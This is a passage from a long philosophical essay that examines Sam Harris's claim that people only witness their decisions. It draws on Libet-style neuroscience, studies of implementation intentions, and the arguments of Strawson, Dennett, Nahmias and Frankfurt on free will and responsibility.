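Suppose Anna is about to play the comedy when she remembers promising her brother to save it for the weekend, so she puts on the thriller instead. Philosophers call the view that conscious thought has no effects *epiphenomenalism*. If it is true, remembering the promise made no difference, because some unconscious process in her brain produced both the thought and the switch. Baumeister, Masicampo and Vohs (2011), in *Do Conscious Thoughts Cause Behavior?*, trace one version of this view to Thomas Huxley, who in 1874 compared conscious thought to the steam whistle on a locomotive. The engine makes the whistle sound, but the whistle doesn't help move the train.

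A more modest claim is that consciousness comes too late for some acts. Anna's thumb may already have been moving when she became aware of deciding to press the button, but remembering the promise could still have determined which film she pressed it for.

Or a witness might be someone whose conscious thoughts affect her decisions but have causes she didn't choose. Anna remembered the promise without deciding to, perhaps because an actor in the trailer looked like her brother, and remembering it changed what she watched.

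Deliberation is mere commentary only if conscious thought has no effects at all. Harris can't believe that, since he accepts that planning and reasoning guide what people do. But people often treat evidence for the weaker claims as evidence for this strong one. Some psychologists, for example, have argued that if brain activity precedes a conscious intention, the intention can't cause the action. Baumeister and colleagues answer with a comparison from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Someone has to light a match before a fuse burns, but the fuse still helps set off the bomb. If something with an earlier cause couldn't itself be a cause, the brain activity wouldn't cause anything either, because it has earlier causes too.

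### Libet's clock

The best-known evidence that conscious intention comes late is from experiments by the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet in the 1980s. He asked people to watch a pointer going round a clock face, move a finger or wrist whenever they felt like it, and then report where the pointer had been when they became aware of intending to move. Meanwhile, electrodes on the scalp recorded the *readiness potential*, a slow build-up of electrical activity that precedes voluntary movements. According to *Decoding time from space*, a 2026 review of the clock method, this build-up tended to begin about 300 milliseconds or more before the time people reported.

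Many people concluded that the brain decides to move before the person does. Libet didn't reject free will, because he thought people could still consciously stop a movement that had begun unconsciously. *Free will beyond confusion*, also from 2026, points out that Libet and his colleagues found that the build-up doesn't always lead to a movement. The decision to stop probably has unconscious causes too, but it could still stop the movement.

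People's reports of when they decided are less reliable than the brain recordings. Banks and Isham (2009), in *We Infer Rather Than Perceive the Moment We Decided to Act*, played a beep between 5 and 60 milliseconds after people moved, to make them think they had moved slightly later than they had. The later the beep, the later people said they had decided. At every delay except the shortest, they placed their decision after their muscles had started to act. In a second experiment, people who watched their hand on a video delayed by 120 milliseconds reported deciding 44 milliseconds later than people who saw it without delay.

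So people seem to work out when they decided partly from when they think they acted. This weakens Libet's argument, because his participants may have become aware of their intentions earlier than they said. But it also gives Harris some support, since people partly reconstruct even the time of a decision.

### Could the build-up be noise?

A single recording from the scalp is too noisy to show the readiness potential clearly, so researchers line up many recordings at the moment of movement and average the activity that came before it. This leaves out the times when the activity rose and fell without leading to a movement. In 2012, the neuroscientist Aaron Schurger and his colleagues argued that random fluctuations could look like the gradual preparation of a movement when averaged this way.

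*Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements* (Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes, 2023) explains how the model works. A level of activity starts at zero and changes in small steps. Each step adds a constant amount, adds or subtracts a random amount, and subtracts a fixed fraction of the current level. When the level reaches a threshold, the person moves.

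Suppose that at each step the push adds 1 and the level falls by a tenth. Without the random part, the level would climb towards 10 and stay there, because it would then lose as much as it gained. If the threshold is 12, the person would never move. With the random part, the level wanders up and down until it happens to cross 12. It has usually been rising just before it crosses, so the average level before many crossings climbs smoothly, much like the readiness potential, even though no decision marks the start of the climb. If this is right, the brain commits to moving much later than Libet supposed.

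*Free Will and Neuroscience*, a 2016 review, describes a prediction of the model that Schurger's group confirmed. People pressed a button, sometimes when they liked and sometimes in response to an unpredictable sound. When they responded fastest to the sound, their brain activity had begun building up slowly well before it. The model explains this because people would respond faster if their brain activity happened to be near the threshold when the sound came. The build-up couldn't have been preparation to respond, since they didn't know when to expect the sound.

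Bogler and colleagues think people have read too much into the model. They consider the evidence for random fluctuations only indirect, because a model without randomness during the climb can also explain the data. In one such model, the level rises steadily, but at a different speed each time. The start of the climb then determines when the movement will happen, which is closer to what worried people about Libet's results.

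They also found that the constant push contributes more than the random part. When they simulated 10,000 movements, about 53% came within five seconds, while the push was still raising the level. It is therefore misleading to say that random fluctuations alone trigger the movements.

The push stands for the demand to move, which presumably comes from the participant's agreement to follow the instructions. *The performance of mind*, a 2026 paper, argues that people in Libet's experiment had consciously decided to move their finger before the build-up began, and that only their awareness of the exact timing came late.

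### Asking people whether they were about to move

In a newer experiment, *Probing for intentions*, Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) asked 24 students to wait about three seconds and then press a key whenever they felt like it. On roughly half of the trials, a tone sounded before they pressed, and they had to hold still and say whether they had already been preparing to press.

The researchers analysed the 20 students who had a visible readiness potential. On average, each said yes on 20 trials and no on 33, and pressed the key anyway within a fifth of a second after the tone on another 16. The readiness potential before the tone was about the same whether students said yes or no. It was clearer when they failed to stop, presumably because the tone came too late. Counting these failures as "yes" answers produced a difference between yes and no, which may explain why earlier experiments had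 linked the readiness potential to awareness of preparing.

The researchers also simulated several accounts of the readiness potential. In their version of Libet's view, people answer yes if their brain has already made an unconscious decision to move. That predicts a larger build-up before "yes" answers, but the researchers didn't find one. Random accumulation fitted the results if people based their answers on whether the activity kept rising after the tone.

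But someone who agrees with Libet could also predict no difference, because if the early preparation is entirely unconscious, people can't report it even when asked. Gavenas and colleagues acknowledge that every model they tested fits the results if people's answers depend on some other brain activity. The experiment is good evidence that the early build-up isn't a conscious intention, but the build-up could still be an unconscious decision.

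Researchers still disagree about this in 2026. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, consider the causal interpretation of the readiness potential refuted, because random accumulation makes the potential an artefact of averaging. That seems too strong, given the objections from Bogler and colleagues. *Superstitious conditioning shapes the illusory experience of free will under causal determinism*, also from 2026, accepts that the readiness potential may not mark the start of an action, but cites later research as finding that brain activity encodes the outcome of decisions at least seven to ten seconds before people are aware of willing anything. Brain activity can help predict a choice without determining it, just as someone's age helps predict how she will vote.

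### Moving a finger and choosing for a reason

Even if Libet was right about finger movements, the result may not apply to most decisions. His participants had already agreed to move and had no reason to prefer one moment to another. Baumeister, Masicampo and Vohs (2015), in *Conscious Thoughts and the Causation of Behavior*, add that Libet told them not to plan their movements, although planning is one of the few things conscious thought might have helped with in that situation.

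Anna's choice between two films is minor, but it gives her something to think about. If she spends ten minutes reading reviews, what she reads could explain why she presses the button for one film and not the other, even if her awareness of pressing it lags a third of a second behind her brain activity.

This doesn't prove that conscious thought has more influence in such cases. The unconscious part of Anna's brain could, in principle, make the whole decision while she reads. But we can't find out whether it does by timing the last moments before a movement.

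### Choices that seem to come earlier than they did

In 1999, Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley proposed that the experience of willing an action is often just an inference, made after the fact, that one's thoughts caused it. On their view, this feeling plays no part in producing the action. The psychologist Adam Bear describes their proposal in Scientific American's *What Neuroscience Says about Free Will*.

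This would explain how people can feel responsible for something they didn't do. But even if people always inferred that they had willed an action, the inference could often be correct. Someone who finds wet footprints in the hall and infers that a person came in from the rain is usually right. The feeling of willing an action is also different from the thoughts that precede it. Anna's memory of the promise came early enough to change her mind, even if her feeling that she chose the thriller came too late to affect anything.

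Wegner later wrote that "compass readings do not steer the boat". But a helmsman who reads the compass may turn the wheel because of what it shows. The comparison leaves open whether conscious experience has a similar indirect influence.

Bear and Bloom (2016), in *A Simple Task Uncovers a Postdictive Illusion of Choice*, tested whether a choice can seem to come before something that influenced it. Twenty-five people repeatedly saw five white circles and quickly chose one in their heads. After between 50 and 1,000 milliseconds, one circle turned red. The participants then said whether they had chosen that circle, chosen another, or run out of time. A computer picked the red circle at random, so people who had finished choosing before it turned red should have picked it about 20% of the time. When the delay was very short, they claimed to have picked it more than 30% of the time, but with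 longer delays the figure fell to near 20%.

The effect could occur even if most of these choices were real. Suppose the red circle influenced people on one trial in eight, and they chose without its influence on the rest. They would report choosing it on those 12.5% of trials and on a fifth of the others, for a total of 30%.

People might also have reported their choices selectively. Someone leaning towards one circle might say she had chosen it if it turned red, but say she had run out of time if a different one did. This would raise the figure above 20% even if the colour never influenced a choice.

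An experiment by Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *The postdictive effect of choice reflects the modulation of attention on choice*, makes selective reporting a less likely explanation. They showed 25 people two circles that changed colour at the same time, so that the red one no longer stood out. At the shortest delay, people said they had run out of time on 38% of trials, which left plenty of room for selective reporting, yet the effect almost disappeared. In a second experiment, the effect returned when small bars drew attention to the red circle as it changed, but not when they drew attention to the other circle.

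The sudden change probably attracts people's attention while they are still choosing, and they then misjudge whether the change or the choice came first. Shen and colleagues mention another possibility, that people had chosen but hadn't yet stored their choice properly in memory. The effect is strongest at delays of about a quarter of a second or less, and Bear allows that it may apply only to quick choices made without much thought. It probably doesn't explain why someone accepted a job after thinking about it for a month.

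### Making a plan in advance

Researchers can test whether conscious thought changes behaviour by giving some people a particular thing to think about and seeing whether they later act differently. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer has done this with *implementation intentions*, which are plans of the form "If situation Y arises, I will do X". In one study that Baumeister and colleagues describe, all the participants were women who wanted to examine their breasts for signs of cancer. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to make a specific plan, and all of those women later said they had done the examination, compared with about half of the others. These figures rely on the women's own reports, but many other studies also found that people with such plans were more likely to do what they intended.

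*Implementation intentions and goal achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) combined 94 tests and found that making a plan improved goal achievement by an average of 0.65 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with a plan did better than about 74% of people without one. Across the 642 tests available by 2024, effects ranged from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the outcome.

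These plans work partly by making conscious decisions less necessary later. Someone who plans on Monday to go for a run when she gets home on Tuesday is quicker to notice the opportunity and starts more automatically. If a scientist measured her brain as she reached for her running shoes, he might find little sign of a conscious decision, because she had already made it on Monday.

Plans may also do more than create a habit. In an experiment described in Baumeister and colleagues' 2011 review, some people planned to respond to a cue with a particular behaviour, while others practised linking the two. Both methods worked at first, but the plans worked better after a week.

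### What people think about matters

The 2011 review covers many other experiments in which researchers randomly assigned people to think about different things. Students who imagined studying hard for an exam got better marks, while students who imagined receiving a high mark didn't clearly improve. Golfers who imagined holing a putt putted better, and those who imagined narrowly missing did worse. So the effects depended on what people thought about.

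In other experiments, researchers hindered people's conscious thinking by occupying them with another task, which reduced their performance on logic problems to the level of guessing. Performance improved when people were offered a reward for correct answers, but not when they were exposed to subtle hints about being logical. Baumeister and colleagues conclude that logical reasoning depends on conscious thought. But a distracting task could also use up the brain's capacity for complex reasoning, whether or not that reasoning requires consciousness.

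Much of this research predates the large efforts to repeat psychologists' experiments, so some of the individual findings may not hold up. The review also found hardly any evidence that conscious thoughts control movements directly. Their influence usually came after a delay, and unconscious processes were probably responsible for much of what happened in between. When people deliberately try to control a well-practised skill, they often perform it worse.

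The experimenter's instructions might have changed people's behaviour unconsciously, with their conscious thoughts as a side effect. Baumeister and colleagues consider this unlikely because they think people can process single words unconsciously but not whole sentences. They note that even researchers who think conscious thought is unnecessary rely on it when they explain a task to participants. If people can't process whole sentences unconsciously, conscious thought played some part in getting the plan into their minds.

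### A thought and the awareness of it

These experiments still can't separate the effect of being conscious of a plan from the effect of the brain process that carries it. When a woman thinks "If I get home before six, I'll go for a run", she is aware of the thought, and a process in her brain stores it and later helps to get her out of the door. The experimenter's instructions cause both the awareness and the brain process. To find out whether awareness makes a difference of its own, the experimenter would have to produce exactly the same brain process without it and see whether she still went running. Nobody knows how to do that, and if awareness is part of the brain process, it may be impossible even in principle.

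Baumeister and colleagues acknowledge this. They distinguish the claim that conscious thoughts have no effects, which they think the evidence refutes, from the claim that the same thoughts would have had the same effects if they had been unconscious. They admit that their review has "little to say" about the second claim, but they suggest that consciousness may help to share information between parts of the brain and to build sequences of thought too complex for unconscious processes. If so, people might not be able to make complex plans without it.

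Harris could therefore accept everything these experiments found and still call people witnesses. He could say that Anna's memory of the promise changed which film she watched, but that her awareness of the memory contributed nothing. Her deliberation would have led her to choose a different film, so it would not be mere commentary. To conclude that *she* only watched the decision happen, he also has to assume that she is nothing more than her awareness.

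## Is a person more than the conscious witness of their thoughts?

Harris calls people witnesses mainly because he thinks they don't choose their thoughts. He can argue for this without an experiment, because a listener who chose the thought of *Alien* in advance would already be thinking of it. Decisions seem to work the same way, since if she chose in advance to decide on *Alien*, she would already have decided on it.

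### Waiting for a thought to arrive

Galen Strawson (2003), in *Mental ballistics*, defends a similar view. He believes that most thinking is ballistic, like a ball that the thrower can't control once it has left her hand. According to Seli (2017), in *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity*, Strawson holds that people can act mentally in only two ways. They can will something to happen, and they can prepare for thoughts to come, for instance by concentrating on a problem or clearing their heads. After that, he thinks, they can only wait for the thoughts to come.

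The idea that a person only witnesses their thoughts describes remembering well. Suppose Anna wants the name of an actor. She can picture his face, think of his other films and go through the alphabet, but then the name either comes to her or it doesn't. Reasoning is partly like this too. Once she notices that the film starts at ten o'clock and lasts ninety minutes, she can't help concluding that it will finish at half past eleven.

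Strawson extends this to decisions. In a passage that the philosopher Wayne Wu quotes, he writes that the step from reasons to a choice feels to some people like an action but is "really just reflex". He calls it a "distinctively rational reflex", which makes it very different from a knee jerk. *Contra Sam Harris on Free Will* gives the example of a plane passenger choosing orange juice. She will choose something else if she hears that the juice is poisoned, but telling her leg not to jerk won't stop it when a doctor taps her knee. So even if Strawson is right that she doesn't *perform* her decision, it still depends on what she believes and wants.

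Strawson relies partly on introspection, since it doesn't feel to him as if he brings his thoughts about. Seli suspects that Strawson's theory has shaped this feeling. People usually underestimate the time between a voluntary action and its result, and psychologists use this as an indirect measure of how much people feel in control. In a 2014 experiment that Seli cites, people who had just read essays against free will underestimated it less. The experiment was about bodily movements, but if one essay can weaken someone's sense of control, years of thinking about the subject might too. Harris's listeners also look for their free will just after hearing him deny that it exists.

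Strawson also argues that people can only influence their thoughts indirectly, by doing something else, and so don't control them. Seli thinks this standard is too strict, because people don't have direct control over willing or concentrating either, and Strawson counts both as actions.

### Thinking of seven animals

In *Mental action* (2009), Alfred Mele distinguishes trying to do something from trying to bring it about that one does it. His example is thinking of seven animals whose names begin with "g". Perhaps nobody can, strictly speaking, try to think of those particular seven names, because trying to think of "gibbon" would mean having thought of it already. But someone can try to bring it about that she thinks of seven such names, and she can succeed by keeping her attention on the task and silently counting the names that occur to her.

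The argument that we can't choose our thoughts in advance applies only to trying to think a specific thought. A person who lists seven animals beginning with "g" didn't select "gibbon" before it came to mind, but she did set out to find such animals, and she found them. If she hadn't tried, she would probably have been thinking about something else.

In *The Scope of Mental Agency*, Dorsch makes a similar point about judgements, although he thinks people can't form them at will. Someone who posts a letter sends it, although its arrival isn't something she does. In the same way, someone can deliberately bring about a judgement even though its occurrence is not an action. Dorsch also suggests that judgements seem passive because we are aware of them from the inside, as events in our own minds. If the sender could experience the letter's arrival in that way, it would probably seem passive to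 her too. If he is right, the feeling that a thought just turned up is weak evidence that the thinker did nothing to produce it.

People can also bring wandering thoughts back. In an example from Philosophy Talk's *Thinking and Mental Action*, someone is working on 12 Down in a crossword when a pop song starts running through her head. She can return to the clue because she still has the task in mind. If she had been daydreaming, she would have had no task to return to.

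Harris could reply that she still didn't choose which animals came to mind. That's true, but we don't usually expect control to cover every detail. An angler chooses the lake, the bait and when to go home, and we say that she caught the fish even though she didn't choose which one would bite.

### Control over time

Harris writes that events in his brain that he "could not inspect or influence" chose coffee for him. Dennett replies that Harris can influence such events beforehand, for example by reminding himself of something, but not while they are affecting his choice. A tennis player can't adjust the unconscious machinery that selects her shot once the serve is on its way, but her return isn't involuntary, and she can change how she plays by practising.

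In Dennett's account, a choice can change a person's brain in ways she can't observe, and those changes help to determine what she chooses later. Dennett thinks Harris misses this because Harris "shrinks the *me* to a dimensionless point", a witness who waits inside the mind for decisions that come from elsewhere. *Contra Sam Harris on Free Will* gives an example from its author's life. Years ago he decided to tell himself that he loved broccoli, and he began eating it more often. Within a couple of years he did like it. When he wants some now, the desire presumably arrives unbidden, just as Harris's desire for coffee did, but it is there partly because of his earlier decision.

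In *Free Will*, Harris says that someone who clears her house of sweets makes it unlikely that she'll eat dessert that evening, but that she can't know why she was able to clear them out today and not yesterday. Dennett answers that she may know exactly which train of thought led her to do it. Even if she doesn't, clearing out the sweets still affects what she eats. Harris has raised a question about the earlier decision without showing that it had no influence on the later one.

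Steering a car takes time. We can't tell from a photograph whether a driver is steering or the wheel has locked; we have to watch what happens when the road bends. If control over one's decisions is similar, we shouldn't expect to find it by examining the moment when a thought appears. He might object that there is only a witness at each moment, and that a series of witnesses can't add up to someone in control, but that doesn't follow if control is exercised over time.

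### The six of clubs

Harris also asks whether he is free to do something that doesn't occur to him, and answers, "Of course not." Dennett gives the example of a bridge player who wins a trick with her ace. She should have played a low card, such as her six of clubs, but she didn't think of it. He contrasts her with a mechanical doll that always plays its highest card. The doll wasn't free to play the six, because it would have played the ace whatever was happening in the game. The player could have played the six if it had occurred to her, and in other circumstances it would have. Dennett accepts that she would overlook the six every time if we returned her to exactly the same state, but he doesn't think this shows that she lacks the ability that makes bridge worth playing.

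Harris's listener is in a similar position. She would probably have thought of *The Wizard of Oz* if someone had mentioned Kansas, whereas a person who had never heard of the film could not have thought of it. But the bridge player's partner can complain that she should have thought of the six, because she had a reason to, while the listener had no particular reason to think of *The Wizard of Oz*. Harris presents the film exercise as the freest choice anyone will ever make. If freedom involves responding to what matters in a situation, as Dennett believes, the exercise is a poor example of it because it gives people almost nothing to respond to.

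Dennett's account works less well for lapses by people who are usually competent. Suppose the player normally notices such opportunities but was exhausted that evening. She still had the general ability, but that may not have made the six available to her at that moment. Dennett says the ability is reliable but not perfect, which doesn't tell us when a particular lapse is her fault.

### Intentions from nowhere

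Harris asks how people can be free if everything they intend results from events in the brain that they neither intend nor know about. Dennett considers it the height of freedom when a person's intention results from her own thoughts about what would be best. She also doesn't have to be aware of all the causes to be free. Someone who says "thank you" out of habit does so freely, because she would have kept quiet if she'd had a reason to.

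He adds that an intention without any apparent cause would feel alien, a "horrible interloper", as in alien hand syndrome, where a person's hand moves without their control. *Contra Sam Harris on Free Will* describes a patient who put a cigarette in her mouth with her right hand, but her left hand pulled it out and threw it away. She said, "I guess 'he' doesn't want me to smoke that cigarette."

However, the patient's hand didn't move without a cause, since something in her brain moved it. The movement presumably seemed alien because it conflicted with what she wanted and was trying to do. So a cause isn't enough to make an intention someone's own, and it also matters how that cause is related to the rest of her mind. (Harry Frankfurt and other philosophers have proposed different accounts of this relation.)

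The essay's author thinks such conditions are a problem for Harris, because if everyone only witnessed their actions, every hand would be an alien hand. Harris can answer that most people's movements match their intentions, while this patient's did not. He already distinguishes voluntary from involuntary behaviour, so he can say this without accepting that anyone originates their intentions. But he then needs to explain what "witness" means, since a witness usually can't make events match their intentions.

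### Causes that have causes

Nahmias accepts that people's conscious thoughts have earlier causes, which they probably can't fully understand. "But causes can be caused," he writes. A woman who plans how to get twelve jobs done before lunch, and resists the temptation to give up halfway, affects what her body does. He calls such people authors, "since authors can create even if caused to do so".

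Nahmias also suggests why scientists might conclude that the brain makes decisions while the conscious person merely looks on. Neuroscientists can't yet explain how brain processes give rise to conscious ones, so their explanations of behaviour leave out consciousness. Nahmias thinks this conclusion keeps the picture Harris wants to reject, of a self separate from the brain. He expects a more mature neuroscience to explain how conscious deliberation works, much as organic chemistry explained living things without showing that nothing is alive.

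### The voter and the brain scanner

Harris claims that if a scanner could detect people's choices seconds before they were aware of them, this would challenge their status as conscious agents in control of their inner lives. Nahmias and his colleagues tested whether other people agree by asking them to read a story.

In the story, Mr Jones is in a voting booth, deciding between a Republican and a Democrat. Dr Black, a neuroscientist, is secretly watching Jones's brain activity from a distance. He knows that Jones will vote for the Democrat if his brain enters state D22, and for the Republican if it enters state R16. Black is a diehard Democrat. If he sees any sign that Jones won't vote for the Democrat, he will change Jones's brain activity before Jones is aware of deciding. Jones's brain enters state D22, so Black does nothing and Jones votes for the Democrat.

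Nearly 70% of participants agreed that Jones voted of his own free will and was responsible for his vote. About 20% disagreed, and 10% were neutral. Only a minority agreed that Jones could have chosen not to vote for the Democrat. So at least about a fifth of participants thought he voted freely without agreeing that he could have chosen otherwise. This is a problem for Harris's claim that people ordinarily think free will requires both the ability to do otherwise and conscious authorship.

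The survey doesn't show that people would call Jones free if he were only a witness. Black can predict the vote before Jones is aware of deciding, but Jones has been considering the candidates, and participants may have assumed that his conscious thinking led to state D22. Nahmias would expect this, because he believes most people see a threat to free will only when something bypasses conscious thought. The story also doesn't say whether Jones could explain his vote. "Of his own free will" often just means that nobody forced him, which is a much weaker claim than the ones philosophers debate.

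Dennett cites an earlier survey (Nahmias et al., 2005) in which 60% to 80% of people agreed with statements that fit compatibilism. These results make it hard for Harris to assume, without evidence of his own, that ordinary people share his view of free will.

### Changing the subject

Harris says that "people feel identical to a certain channel of information in their conscious minds". Compatibilists such as Dennett tell them they are much more than this, including everything that goes on unconsciously in their bodies. Harris compares this to telling people they are stardust. It's true, but they don't feel like stardust, and in his view that fact doesn't drive their moral intuitions or the criminal justice system.

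Dennett thinks that since Harris believes the ordinary picture of the self is wrong, he can hardly object when someone replaces it with a better one. An error in that picture doesn't mean there is no self, just as people didn't conclude there was no sun when they learnt that it doesn't go round the earth.

The sun and Harris's example of Atlantis suggest different answers because different amounts of the old belief survived. People were wrong about how the sun moves, but right that it is bright, gives heat and makes crops grow. Someone who calls Sicily Atlantis has kept little of the Atlantis story except that it was an island. We need to ask how much of what people care about in free will would survive if nobody were the ultimate source of their choices. *Contra Sam Harris on Free Will* argues that most of it would, including the difference between choice and compulsion, and the point of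 deliberating. Harris thinks the part that would be lost is the one that matters.

The comparison with stardust also seems unfair. Where Anna's atoms came from doesn't affect whether she prefers comedies to thrillers, but her unconscious memories and habits strongly affect it. We also ordinarily speak of people as more than their awareness. If Anna forgets her brother's birthday, she will say "I forgot" and apologise, and he probably wouldn't accept the excuse that only her memory was at fault. People may feel identical with their conscious minds when they sit quietly and pay attention to them, but they treat themselves and each other as more than that the rest of the time.

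### What evidence would settle it?

A more direct survey could test whether people accept the authorship condition by giving them three versions of Anna's choice of film. In the first, she thinks about the films and correctly explains her decision. In the second, she thinks about them but can't say why she preferred the comedy. In the third, an unconscious process fixes her choice and her thinking has no effect. Participants would say whether the choice was her own and whether her brother could fairly blame her for breaking her promise. If they accept the authorship condition, they should deny that the choice was hers in both the second and third cases. If Nahmias is right, most should deny it only in the third.

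Harris could object that people give shallow answers to questions they haven't thought about. To address this, the researchers could ask again after participants had done his film exercise and heard the replies to it. If the answers still changed with the wording of the questions, there might be no single ordinary idea of free will.

Even a clear result would show only what people mean. *Contra Myself on Free Will*, a follow-up to *Contra Sam Harris on Free Will* by the same author, criticises the earlier essay for relying too much on how people talk. A woman may sincerely believe she is psychic and be wrong. Likewise, people may have a real experience when they deliberate but be wrong to call it free will.

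He suspects that this experience depends on ignorance. He imagines showing a student, who feels that his life could go in a thousand directions, photographs of his future as an accountant in Texas. The student's sense of freedom would vanish, though his future is no more determined than it was five minutes earlier. But the student could then decide to move to Japan instead. To prevent this, the author suggests wiping the student's memory afterwards. The example works only if the student can't act on what he knows, and that alone might explain why he stops feeling free.

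### Is the dispute only about words?

*Contra Sam Harris on Free Will*, which also appeared on the forum LessWrong in January 2026, breaks the choice of a film into steps. Its author sets himself the goal of naming a film and decides how to do it. He tries to recall titles, and some come to mind. He imagines saying each one, considers how much he likes it and commits to an answer. Then he says it and reflects on whether it was a good choice.

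He grants that he can't observe where the titles come from, but he thinks his conscious mind helps to govern what happens next. If someone warns him that everyone will laugh if he says *My Little Pony*, he may well choose another film. He therefore identifies free will with the whole process, including its unconscious parts. In his view, whether someone acted freely depends on whether this process took place, so a reflex doesn't count. A man who hands over his wallet at gunpoint still has a little free will, because he can consider his few options, but probably not enough to be responsible.

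Some readers replied that this is a dispute about words. One said that the author and Harris "agree about how the brain works" and differ only over what to call things. This reader thought Harris was arguing against people who believe that consciousness lets them escape physical causes, not denying that consciousness has effects. Another thought the question was which terms to use with which audience. The author admitted very little empirical difference, but said he still preferred an account that doesn't treat choosing a drink as much the same as having a muscle spasm. Vinding avoids this dispute about words by criticising Harris's claims without defending free will or discussing what most people mean by it.

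A useful test is to drop the phrase "free will" and see what disagreement remains. Harris and the essay's author agree that deliberation is a physical process, that nobody chose the person they started out as, and that nobody deserves to suffer simply for having done wrong. They differ mostly about which distinctions to emphasise. Harris and Dennett have a more substantial disagreement that would remain without the phrase, because Dennett holds that people can deserve praise and punishment.

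### The Basic Argument

Strawson has an argument against this kind of desert that survives all these replies. He calls it the Basic Argument, and in *The Bounds of Freedom* he gives several versions of it. The shortest goes roughly like this:

1. People do what they do, in the situation they are in, because of the way they are.
2. So to be ultimately responsible for what they do, they would have to be ultimately responsible for the way they are, at least in certain mental respects.
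3. Nobody can be ultimately responsible for the way they are.
4. So nobody can be ultimately responsible for what they do.

A longer version defends the third step. Suppose Anna keeps her promise to her brother because she is conscientious. To be ultimately responsible for being conscientious, she must have deliberately made herself so. Perhaps she did, at fifteen, after letting a friend down. But she must already have had a character that made her care about this. To be ultimately responsible for that character, she must have chosen it too, on the basis of a still earlier one. The series has to start somewhere, and she must have made the first choice using preferences she hadn't chosen.

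Strawson accepts that people can change themselves, but he argues that what they try to change, how they go about it and how far they succeed all depend on the way they already are. The man who taught himself to like broccoli did so because he already wanted to eat more healthily. Indeterminism wouldn't help either, because people aren't responsible for how a random event in their brain turns out.

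This argument doesn't depend on thoughts arriving unchosen or on people inventing their reasons. Even if Dennett is right that Anna's earlier choices shape her later ones, and Nahmias is right that her conscious thoughts have effects, neither point refutes the argument.

One might question the second step. In an example from *Contra Sam Harris on Free Will*, a man chooses a product for his company to make because he thinks it will sell well. He didn't found the company or decide that it should make money, but we would still say that he decided which product to make. Strawson could agree, and deny only that the man is *ultimately* responsible for that decision. Strawson's more controversial claim is that without ultimate responsibility, nobody can truly deserve praise or blame without qualification.

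Many philosophers answer that a normal adult who acts without compulsion is responsible enough, and that ultimate responsibility is unnecessary. Strawson grants that such people are fully responsible in an important sense, but he insists that it isn't the only sense. *Luck Swallows Everything* (Strawson, 1998) mentions a position that combines the two views, on which people are certainly free agents but can't be ultimately responsible for what they do.

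Dennett also accepts that nobody is ultimately responsible. People would have to be the original cause of themselves, which he considers nonsense, so he sees no reason to regret the lack of ultimate responsibility. He thinks they can still be partly or largely responsible, even for their characters, because each effort to improve oneself builds on earlier efforts. The first of these depended on luck and on other people, but he doesn't think this removes responsibility for the later ones. He compares moral rules with those of sport, where the rules that work best make no allowance for a player's upbringing, and dirty players get red cards regardless of how they came to play that way.

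The comparison gives us a good reason to have penalties, since few people would want to play football without them. It doesn't show that a player deserves one in Pereboom's basic sense, in which blame is deserved whether or not it does any good. Dennett defends punishment largely by appeal to its benefits, so he may not have answered Strawson's question about whether anyone deserves punishment regardless of its benefits.

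*Contra Myself on Free Will* tests whether such benefits are all that people want. In its example, a woman kills her children because she no longer wants them. She is then sterilised, and only one police officer knows what she did, so punishing her would neither protect nor deter anyone. The author finds it monstrous to let her go. He isn't sure this works, but he suggests that she might deserve blame just because her own deliberation produced the crime, even though she didn't make herself who she is. If so, desert needs more than good consequences but less than ultimate responsibility.

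He also worries about love and admiration. If a murderer doesn't deserve hatred because he didn't choose his genes and upbringing, it seems Gandhi doesn't deserve admiration either. But people go on admiring a violinist after learning that she was born with perfect pitch. It is less clear that Anna's brother would go on resenting her for a broken promise if he could trace its causes back to her childhood.

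## Can a decision be one's own if one is wrong about why one made it?

Philosophers who think people can be responsible without being *ultimately* responsible still have to say which decisions are a person's own, and whether it matters if the person is wrong about her reasons. Compatibilists have given several answers, and most of them treat the question as one about moral responsibility, asking when it is fair to praise or blame someone for a decision.

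Suppose Frank, the employer who doesn't know he has a gender bias, now needs a head of security, and this time he gets every fact about Arno and Maureen right. Arno has fifteen years' experience but no formal training, while Maureen has a degree in security management but little experience. Frank decides that experience matters most and hires Arno. If Arno had had the degree and Maureen the experience, Frank would have decided that training mattered most and still hired Arno. He doesn't know this, and he sincerely tells Maureen that the job called for experience.

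Even if experience was Frank's agential reason, in Sandis's sense, he is wrong about why he preferred Arno to Maureen.

### Changing the criteria to fit the candidate

Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen reported this kind of bias in *Constructed Criteria* (2005). They had people assess men and women for the job of police chief. Some applicants were streetwise but had little formal education, and others were well educated but less streetwise. The researchers varied which record went with a man's name and which with a woman's. People saw the same strengths in a man and a woman with the same record, but they rated whichever strengths the man had as more important for the job and didn't do this for the woman.

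In another of their experiments, the discrimination disappeared among people who had to commit to criteria before learning the applicant's sex. This suggests that the shifting criteria helped produce the decisions and weren't just excuses for them. People who shifted their criteria to favour men also tended to consider themselves more objective.

These experiments were small, and a larger one contradicts them. In *Creative destruction in science* (2020), Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, including Uhlmann himself, combined materials from the 2005 paper and a 2007 follow-up. None of the original effects reappeared, and some went the other way. Men slightly favoured the female candidates, by 0.13 standard deviations, and women showed almost no preference. People who considered themselves highly objective chose criteria that favoured women. Of the 194 researchers who forecast the results, 184 had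 predicted that men would discriminate against women. A Japanese study, *Effects of self-perceived objectivity on hiring decisions*, re-examined one of the 2007 experiments with male students and found no significant effects.

Attitudes may have changed in fifteen years, and participants may have become warier of psychologists. People who had taken part in similar studies were more likely to favour women, and Tierney and colleagues suggest that some men overcorrected for fear of appearing sexist. If so, these men may also have had a hidden motive, and any who sincerely cited qualifications would be much like Frank, with the sexes reversed. We can't tell from the experiments how many real employers are like Frank, but he needn't be typical for us to ask whether his decision was his own.

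### Endorsing the desire one acts on

In a 1971 article, Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their desires. A drug addict may want the drug and also want not to be moved by this craving. If he gives in, he takes the drug against his will, in a sense. Another addict may be glad to be moved by his craving, and he takes the drug willingly. For Frankfurt, people act of their own free will when the desire that moves them is one they want to be moved by.

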